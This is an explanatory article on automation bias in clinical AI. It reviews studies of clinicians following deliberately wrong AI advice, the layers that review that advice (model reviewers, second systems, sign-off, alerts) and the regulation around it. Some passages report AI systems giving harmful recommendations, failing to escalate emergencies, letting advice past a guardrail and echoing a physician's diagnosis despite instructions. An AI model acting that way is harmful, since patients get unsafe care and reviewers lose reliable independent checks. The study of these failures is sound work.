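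A fair trial would give the assistant the man's case with and without the note, and with and without the swollen calf. It would also need many patients whose breathlessness is caused only by heart failure, because an assistant that sends every patient for a scan would pass a test made up entirely of cases where a clot was missed.

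## Clinicians who review AI advice

Even an assistant that passed such a trial would sometimes be wrong, and the most common safeguard is a clinician who reads its advice and decides whether to follow it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act calls for human oversight of AI in high-risk fields such as healthcare. Such oversight protects patients only if clinicians can still recognise bad advice after reading it.

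### How advice becomes an anchor

Suppose the breathless man's doctor opens his record and finds that an AI assistant has suggested worsening heart failure. The suggestion can influence her as the triage note did. She might accept the wrong diagnosis, which researchers call an error of commission. She might also never look at his legs because the assistant didn't mention them, which is an error of omission.

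One measure of this influence is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their own estimate towards the adviser's:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a doctor first puts the probability of embolism at 40%, the assistant's estimate is 10%, and she settles on 25%, the weight of the advice is 0.5 because she moved halfway to the assistant's estimate. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

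*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that 0.5 is generally a sensible weight for well-meant, independent advice, and that people usually give advice a weight of only about 0.3. Norman's objection applies here too, because an accurate system's opinion is evidence. Reviewers go wrong when they give bad advice as much weight as good advice, so most experiments on reviewers include some wrong advice.

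Inaccurate advice from an AI may be no more likely to mislead reviewers than inaccurate advice from a colleague. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the participants less accurate whichever label it had.

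### Wrong advice compared with none

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The clinicians read vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. They diagnosed two patients without AI and six with it. For three of those six, the predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older, according to Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

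Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap marking the parts of the chest X-ray that influenced the model. Without AI, accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows the change from that figure, in percentage points.

| Predictions | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

These are percentages of assessments, not of patients. Clinicians made three assessments per vignette, one for each disease, according to The Hospitalist. A fall of 11.3 points therefore means about one extra wrong assessment for every three patients.

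The harm from a biased prediction was about four times the benefit from a standard one. If a share *b* of patients received biased predictions, the AI without heatmaps would do more harm than good when:

11.3*b* > 2.9(1 − *b*), or *b* > 20%

This treats every error as equally serious, though real errors vary in severity. But it still shows that a hospital could gain on average from an AI that regularly misleads its staff about one group of patients, such as those over 80.

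### Wrong advice compared with right advice

Training clinicians to use AI does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomised 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. All of them could consult a language model's advice on six vignettes, but for one group the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three. That group scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group with accurate advice.

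The percentages are marks on a scoring scheme, so they do not mean that 73.3% of the diagnoses were right. They also average over all six vignettes, only three of which had planted errors. If those errors had no effect on the other three, the loss on the affected vignettes was about 23 points, twice the overall difference of 11.6. Both groups had AI advice, but Patel, in a newsletter about the trial, attributes the overall difference to "AI exposure" and gives it as 14 points. Because no group worked alone, the trial cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

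The same caution applies to an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

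Part of each gap comes from the help that right suggestions gave. But very experienced radiologists would presumably rate well over 45.5% of mammograms correctly on their own, so wrong suggestions must also have done some harm. The result also fits the view that knowledge protects against bias, but not completely.

### Outcomes that contradict the AI

Vinas and colleagues ran two experiments with 223 physicians to test whether doctors who follow bad advice learn from what happens to their patients. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with a rare disease, one at a time. An AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. The physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

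In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians still gave the drug more often to patients labelled "highly sensitive" and judged it more effective for them. The lead author told DHInsights that in the second experiment the drug did nothing, but the physicians still judged it effective.

A label of this kind can produce its own supporting evidence. Suppose a physician gives the drug to 80% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 50% of the others. With the recovery rates from the first experiment, the shares that recover are:

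highly sensitive: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

less sensitive: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%

The first group does better only because more of its patients received the drug. The physician would have to compare treated patients across the two groups to discover that the label is wrong. Vinas and colleagues suggest that automation bias and confirmation bias both contribute, since physicians mostly use the drug where they expect it to work.

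The first experiment is weaker evidence of error than the second. A physician who treated 20 patients in each group could easily see recovery rates 15 points apart by chance, so 60 patients may be too few for her to reject a label from a source she has reason to trust. The belief in the second experiment, that a useless drug works, is harder to defend. The task also gave physicians only the label and the outcome, whereas in practice they could examine the patient.

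### Pathologists with ten seconds to decide

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had ten seconds per image for half of the images. Some genetic tests need a minimum percentage of tumour cells to be reliable, so the researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of a 25% threshold.

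The reported automation bias rate of 7% is 38 out of all 560 assessments made with AI, not the share of correct judgements that the AI overturned. A better measure of vulnerability would divide the 38 by the number of cases in which the expert had been right and the AI was wrong. If the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold in a fifth of the assessments, or 112, the experts would have switched from a right answer to a wrong one in at least a third of the cases where that could happen.

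The AI also corrected 29 wrong judgements, so measured against the 25% threshold, it introduced slightly more errors than it corrected. Yet it reduced the experts' average error from about 14 percentage points to 12, because an estimate can move closer to the truth and still end up on the wrong side of the threshold.

Time pressure did not change how often AI advice led experts to abandon a correct judgement (19 of 280 assessments both with and without the countdown). But in those cases, the experts' average error was 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. A measure of reliance similar to the weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

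Some of the 38 reversals may have nothing to do with the AI. Estimates of tumour cells vary considerably, and an expert's second estimate two weeks later may fall on the other side of the threshold even without AI advice. No group repeated the task without AI, so the study cannot separate this variation from automation bias.

A more recent trial of AI for lung pathology found far less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists adopted wrong AI advice to the patient's detriment in 12 observations, or 0.2%, which is again a share of all observations. An AI that is seldom wrong gives reviewers few chances to be misled, so the low rate does not show that these pathologists were better at catching its errors.

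Evidence from ordinary clinics is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) compared specialists' notes on patients who had first talked to a chatbot with notes on patients who had not. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, which is evidence against specialists copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. It is weaker evidence against anchoring, because a doctor can accept a wrong diagnosis from the chatbot and still write the note in her usual way.

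### Who gives an opinion first

The size of automation bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Of these, the interface is the easiest for hospitals to change. For example, they can require doctors to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Studies summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that this kind of step reduces over-reliance.

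Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, directly compared seeing an AI's analysis before answering with seeing it afterward. They gave 70 US physicians up to six vignettes and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, pasted their answers into the system along with the case, read the AI's analysis, and then kept or revised their answers.

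| | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Enjoyed using the tool | 96% | 98% |
| Would use it in daily work | 96% | 95% |

The scores are percentages of the 19 marks available for the whole analysis. Physicians who answered first scored 75% before they saw the AI's advice. The difference between the physician-first and AI-first groups was not significant (95% confidence interval, 1.7 points in favour of physician first to 7.6 in favour of AI first). However, the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps alone.

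This does not show that seeing the AI's advice first is safer, because the AI scored 87% on its own and physicians who leaned on it heavily would tend to do well. A test of safety would need cases where the AI is wrong, and Everett and colleagues did not plant any errors. Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the advice can also create a new anchor, because a doctor who has written down a diagnosis may be slow to give it up, whether the AI's advice is good or bad.

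Committing first added 57 seconds per case, which was not a significant difference. The gap grew to 92 seconds when the researchers left out six physicians who had not followed the procedure, all of them in the physician-first group. The two groups liked the tool about equally. But these were paid volunteers in a one-hour session, and an extra minute per patient might feel more burdensome at the end of a long clinic.

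When physicians answered first and then read the AI's advice, their marks for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Some of the improvement could have come from taking a second look, since nobody in the trial reconsidered a case without AI.

### A display of agreement that is partly an echo

After the physician and the AI had both given their opinions, the system could show a table of the possible diagnoses. It marked each as the physician's, the AI's or both, with a short comment on the evidence for and against. For the breathless man, such a table might list heart failure under "both" and embolism under "AI", so the doctor would know to look again at embolism.

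The trial does not show how much this display helped, because both groups had access to it. Everett and colleagues point to an earlier study with the same vignettes, in which an unmodified model did not significantly improve physicians' scores. But the comparison between the two studies was not randomised, and 32% of participants in the earlier study had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one.

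The display also has a flaw when the physician goes first, because the AI can see the physician's answer before giving its own. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering that answer. Yet in a sample of 29 cases from the physician-first group, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI had not seen the physician's answer, this happened in only 3% of cases. Clinicians' notes influence models in much the same way.

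A doctor who sees "both" next to heart failure would naturally take it as confirmation, though the AI may only be repeating her answer. The software could avoid this by running the AI's analysis before the AI receives the doctor's answer and hiding the result until she commits to one. Everett and colleagues did not test that arrangement.

Clinicians find it harder to commit to their own judgement before seeing AI advice when the consultation is live. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested an assistant that made suggestions while physicians were still questioning the patient. A suggestion at that point could lead the physician to ask a useful question or to stop questioning early.

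### Whether explanations help reviewers find errors

In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of those points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Some heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviews another study, in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a visual explanation raised it to 88.5%, but the further gain was not significant.

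Written reasoning might be easier to check than a coloured X-ray. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomised 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases with no AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The last column shows how often radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong. A range means that the rate depended on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

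| Output from GPT-4 | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | Matched the AI's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% for its first choice | 2.5 (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 30% |

Radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. However, the last column shows that radiologists matched a wrong AI diagnosis about as often with the reasoning as with the diagnosis alone. This gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that explanations help physicians identify and correct the AI's errors.

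The benefit probably came mostly from cases where the AI was right. GPT-4 was right in one more case out of 20 when it gave step-by-step reasoning than when it gave only a diagnosis. The advantage of the reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for whether the AI was right. It disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues analysed only the cases in which all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, though they note that this excludes the cases where AI support could matter most.

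The ranked list did worst, which is surprising because listing alternatives is a standard remedy for premature closure. But the printed list that helped Kämmer's students only named diagnoses, whereas GPT-4 ranked one first and justified it. In three of the 20 cases, GPT-4's list included the correct diagnosis but did not rank it first. However, the three outputs were wrong in different numbers of cases, from four to seven, and radiologists may have made some of the same mistakes without help. The high rates for the list could partly reflect a few misleading cases.

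*Trusting the Tool* cites research that helps to reconcile these results. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. If the breathless man's assistant writes "no leg swelling", his doctor can check that in seconds. To check a claim that the overall picture favours heart failure, she has to make the diagnosis again. If the reasoning leaves out his legs, she has no statement to check. GPT-4's explanations averaged only 189 words, but a reasoning model's trace is much longer, and a busy reviewer may not finish it.

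### The legal risk of overruling an AI

A doctor who notices an AI's mistake must also be willing to overrule it. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026) describes simulated malpractice cases by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, in which mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer on a scan. When an AI had flagged what the radiologist missed, jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case, more often than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. A smaller share ruled against the radiologist after seeing data on the AI's error rate.

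Jurors see only the patients whom a wrong decision harmed. A radiologist who correctly dismisses a hundred false alarms never has to defend those decisions in court, but she may have to defend dismissing one real finding. Bernstein worries that doctors will order unnecessary scans to protect themselves.

The simulated cases pressure doctors only towards further investigation. If the AI flags an embolism in the breathless man and his doctor disagrees, she has a legal reason to order the scan anyway. If the AI suggests heart failure and she suspects an embolism, the cases give her no reason to skip the scan. But they add no protection against the error of never suspecting an embolism because the AI reassured her.

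## Checks on AI advice before it reaches the patient

Hospitals can also add checks that don't depend on one clinician reading one answer. The table shows what five such checks would need in order to catch each error.

| Check | What it uses | When it acts | Catches anchoring if | Catches premature closure if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model reviews the reasoning | The case, reasoning and answer | After the assistant answers | The reasoning contains the faulty step | It notices that a fact is missing |
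| A second system diagnoses the case | The case without the first answer | Alongside the assistant | The same cue doesn't mislead it | It asks for the missing fact |
| A clinician signs off the advice | The conversation, a summary and a draft message | Before the patient gets any advice | She weighs the findings herself | She goes back to the patient with more questions |
| A fixed rule escalates danger signs | Recorded symptoms and measurements | As soon as a sign is on record | The contrary finding is a listed danger sign | It also reacts to blank fields |
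| Background alerts | The clinician's own notes | During the visit | The notes include the contrary finding | It prompts a question or test in time |

All five checks should work better against anchoring than against premature closure, because a checker can reweigh a recorded fact but not one that nobody collected. Evidence from working clinics is mainly about background alerts. Most evidence on the other checks comes from simulations or old records.

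### Models that review the reasoning

Kenaston and colleagues tested whether models could replace their annotators, who had found errors in GPT-4's answers about cancer notes. Three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google applied the same rubric to about 600 answers, 120 of which the annotators had marked as faulty. In one approach, the reviewing model decided whether there was an error and then narrowed down its type in two further steps. In the other, it answered a separate yes-or-no question about each type.

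| Approach | Agreed with annotators on faulty answers | Agreed on sound answers |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing down in steps | 25–35% | 87–95% |
| One question per type | 28–44% | 91–94% |

The figures for faulty answers are low partly because mislabelling an error counts as a failure, just as missing it does. Kenaston and colleagues report that the models were reasonably good at detecting errors but could not classify them reliably.

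A wrong label does little harm if the flag only sends the answer to a person, as Kenaston and colleagues propose. The label matters more if software acts on the flag, because an anchored answer needs the evidence reweighed, while a premature one needs another question asked. The test was also fairly easy because it covered questions whose answers were in the notes and did not cover treatment recommendations. A model that reviews a reasoning trace may miss whatever the trace leaves out.

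*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Shao and Zhang that added a separate verification stage between the preliminary and final diagnoses. This stage reduced several kinds of reasoning error and moderately improved results on exam questions and published cases, but the gains depended on the model.

### How many errors get past two layers

An invented example shows what a second layer can add. An assistant handles 1,000 consultations and makes an anchoring error in 50. An automated checker flags 80% of the errors (40) and 10% of the sound advice (95), or 135 consultations in total. Staff correct all 40 flagged errors. A clinician also reads all the advice, and would catch 60% of the 50 errors without the checker.

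| | Flagged errors she would catch alone | Unflagged errors she catches | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her misses are unrelated to the checker's | 24 of 40 | 6 of 10 | 4 |
| She shares the checker's blind spots | 28 of 40 | 2 of 10 | 8 |

In both rows she would catch 30 of the 50 errors alone, so testing her accuracy would not distinguish the two situations. But twice as many errors reach patients when she tends to miss the same cases as the checker.

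The example also shows how alert fatigue develops, as people start to ignore warnings because so many are false. Of the 135 flags, 95 (70%) are false alarms. If staff grow tired of them and correct only half of the flagged errors, another 20 errors reach patients, far more than the difference between the rows. The problem is worse when errors are rarer. With 10 errors in 1,000 consultations instead of 50, the same checker would raise 8 correct flags and 99 false ones.

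The checker's false-alarm rate of 10% is realistic, since the models that Kenaston and colleagues tested wrongly found errors in 5% to 13% of the sound answers.

### Measuring shared blind spots

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) argue in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that hospitals should measure this overlap in errors before they adopt a model. Unaided clinicians and the model would each diagnose the same set of the hospital's own cases, and the hospital would count how often both were wrong. In their invented example, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases (0.095 × 0.075). In the example, both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as often.

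The audit is hard to carry out. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. They calculate that a pair with truly independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, because there would be too few shared errors for a reliable estimate. Even with 20,000 cases, the pair would pass only 60% of the time. Few hospitals could establish the correct diagnosis in that many cases. Amoei and colleagues know of no published audit of this kind.

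Clinicians and models may make different mistakes. Amoei and colleagues cite a study of 2,133 vignettes by Zöller and colleagues, in which physicians' errors differed from models' errors more than the models' errors differed from one another. But both can get hard cases wrong. In breast screening, lesions that radiologists find difficult also tend to be difficult for AI.

### A second system that has not seen the answer

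Two checkers are also likely to make some of the same errors if one sees the other's answer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI repeated the physician's diagnoses far more often when it had seen them. A second system should therefore receive the case without the first system's answer. For the breathless man, it should also not see the triage note, which could anchor both systems.

The closest test of this arrangement is Song's *When Does a Second Model Help* (2026), which used 30 non-medical pieces (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same model in fresh conversations found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%.

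This suggests that a review by a different model is more useful than a second review by the same one, but the reviewer's ability may matter as much as whether it is a different model. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the outside models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small outside model, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work. Claude did not do significantly better in a fresh conversation either, although that comparison also changed whether it could see the original request.

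Amoei and colleagues recommend that the hospital ask a second, independent clinician when a clinician and a model disagree. That would also suit a disagreement between the two models about the breathless man. But if both recommend sending him home because neither was given the information about his calf, there is no disagreement to trigger a review.

### Sign-off before the patient sees the advice

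In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Google researchers Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a system in which the AI gathers information but a physician must approve any advice. The system, g-AMIE, is a version of Google's conversational diagnostic system AMIE, built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. It interviews the patient while a separate guardrail agent checks each message and rewrites any that contains individual medical advice. g-AMIE then writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A physician can read the full conversation, edit the note and message, and either send the message or arrange a follow-up consultation.

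In 60 consultations with actors, the guardrail mostly worked, but raters found individual advice in 10% of the conversations. The physicians approved the message in 56 of the 60 cases, sometimes after editing it. They spent about 40% less time reviewing a case than physicians in an earlier study spent on a full text consultation.

Independent doctors judged that the physicians' edits rarely improved the list of diagnoses, making it better in 4 cases and worse in 13. g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was wrong in 11 cases, according to a model that scored accuracy. Even if every improvement and every withheld message involved one of those 11 cases, at least three messages still went out with a wrong leading diagnosis.

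Premature closure may be even harder for the physician to notice. Each scenario had ten warning signs that the interviewer should ask about, and g-AMIE covered 64% of them, compared with 40% and 52% for the two groups of clinicians who worked under the same restrictions. Although g-AMIE missed about a third of the signs, the independent doctors judged that only 6.7% of its cases lacked enough information for a decision. Many of the missing questions may not have mattered, or a well-written summary may have made the gaps less obvious.

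Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that their study probably underestimates clinicians, who don't normally work this way. The study's main comparison doesn't show how much sign-off helps, because a physician reviewed every case in all three groups.

### Fixed rules for danger signs

A rule can escalate a case without anyone weighing the evidence. For example, software could send any breathless patient with one swollen calf for urgent assessment, regardless of the triage note or the assistant's advice. This protects against anchoring only if someone has recorded the swelling. To protect against premature closure, the software would also have to withhold any advice until someone had filled in the leg-swelling field.

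Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, added decision trees for some common conditions to its medical records system in 2019 and 2020. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that staff followed guidelines in over 90% of cases within a year, compared with a national baseline of 40%. Penda made other improvements at the same time, so the decision trees may explain only part of this result. The trees also covered too few situations to help with most diagnoses.

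People can apply fixed rules too. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had a physician watch every conversation between a later version of AMIE and 100 patients of a Boston clinic. The physician had to stop the conversation if the patient asked to stop, if the AI caused serious distress, if there was an immediate risk of harm to the patient or others, or if there was potential for clinical harm.

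None of the 100 conversations met any of these criteria, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Clinic staff had already excluded emergencies, and the study excluded mental health complaints, so the rule about self-harm was unlikely to be useful here. AMIE discussed possible diagnoses with patients before they saw their own doctor, so the study tested live supervision rather than sign-off.

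### Alerts during the visit

Penda later developed AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to review clinicians' notes. Each time clinicians finish a section of the record, the tool shows a green tick, a yellow bell they can open, or a red pop-up they must acknowledge. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship.

In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians. Korom and colleagues analysed 39,849 visits, and outside physicians checked the records of 5,666 of those visits for errors.

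| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

The large reduction in history-taking errors suggests that the tool may help prevent premature closure. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard an abnormal sound in an infant's heart and credits the tool with helping her catch it. "That child would have just gone home," she says. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. However, the physicians in the study saw only the records, so some of the improvement could come from clinicians writing down more of what they had already asked. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it.

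Penda had to balance the risk of missing information against alert fatigue. Early versions raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed that threshold, but missing vital signs still triggered a red alert. Even then, clinicians who saw the alerts in the first month left only slightly fewer serious problems unresolved than colleagues whose alerts the system recorded but did not display. The gap widened after Penda added coaching and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers.

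### Whether patients did better

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial at Penda that measured patient outcomes. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 in favour of the AI group, but the difference was not significant (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

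The adjusted result is in the opposite direction to the raw percentages, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group. The trial makes a large effect unlikely but cannot rule out a modest benefit, because treatment rarely failed in either group. The AI group's notes were again better, with 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis.

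The effect may have been small partly because clinicians often didn't follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed only 19.5% and ignored 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's choice about whether to follow the alert was justified in only 28.4% of cases.

Clinicians also accepted some bad advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier version of the tool gave actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 records (7.8%). Clinicians kept 67 such recommendations in their final notes. But the tool's advice also led them to remove all the risk in their original notes in 118 cases. Penda's own audit of 100 cases with that version had found no unsafe advice. If the true rate were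 7.8%, fewer than 1 in 1,000 random samples of 100 cases would contain no harmful advice. The two sets of reviewers therefore probably used different standards, unless Penda had changed the tool in between.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested whether better notes mean better care. Health workers at two clinics in Nigeria wrote a plan for each of 660 visits, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then examined the same patient independently and, in the main analysis of 491 visits, compared the two plans without knowing which one had been revised.

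Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Giving the model the symptoms the physician had recorded improved its feedback but closed only a small part of the gap.

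This result weakens the evidence from Penda's records, because reviewers there also relied on written notes. But the Nigerian health workers had less training than Penda's clinical officers and did not treat the patients themselves.

### Products with no clinician present

When someone at home asks a consumer chatbot about breathlessness, the only checks on the advice are automated, and the user has to decide whether to follow it. According to Mount Sinai, OpenAI reported that about 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT Health within weeks of its release. But in February, Pye (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds* that only a small group of early users had access, and nobody in the EU, Switzerland or the UK. The 40 million figure therefore probably covers health questions to ChatGPT as a whole.

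If each of those 40 million people had one conversation a day, the hypothetical checker would flag 5.4 million conversations daily. Clinicians couldn't review that many, so the software would have to respond itself, for example by asking another question or telling the user to seek urgent care. False alarms would then send healthy people to hospital instead of wasting a reviewer's time.

Keyword rules would also miss many people in counselling. The accountant never said she was thinking of suicide, only that her colleagues would be better off without her. To catch the risk, a checker would need to understand that remark and connect it with what she had said earlier about her friends and appetite.

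Ranji advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage at present. The Mount Sinai researchers are less restrictive, but advise people with chest pain, shortness of breath or other worrying symptoms to seek medical care directly.

### What regulators require

US rules depend partly on who uses the software. A 2016 law exempts some clinical decision support from regulation as a medical device, and *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets that exemption. The FDA's device policies still apply to software that meets the definition of a medical device, including software for patients or caregivers. The training organisation CITI Program explains that software that gives recommendations to patients generally meets that definition.

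The exemption for software that clinicians use depends partly on whether they can review the basis of a recommendation for themselves. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* notes that the FDA cites automation bias as a reason for such review, especially when time is short. CITI Program's summary also mentions outputs that flag missing or unusual inputs, which could help a clinician notice premature closure.

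Lawyers disagree about whether software for urgent decisions, such as scanning the breathless man, is automatically regulated as a device. JD Supra describes all such software as still subject to device regulation. National Law Review points out that the FDA removed most of the language that made this automatic, and may have left the rest in by mistake.

A requirement for human oversight, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, does not guarantee that the oversight works. According to Amoei and colleagues, guidance on clinical AI seldom states when a person should step in, or how a hospital could check that stepping in helps.
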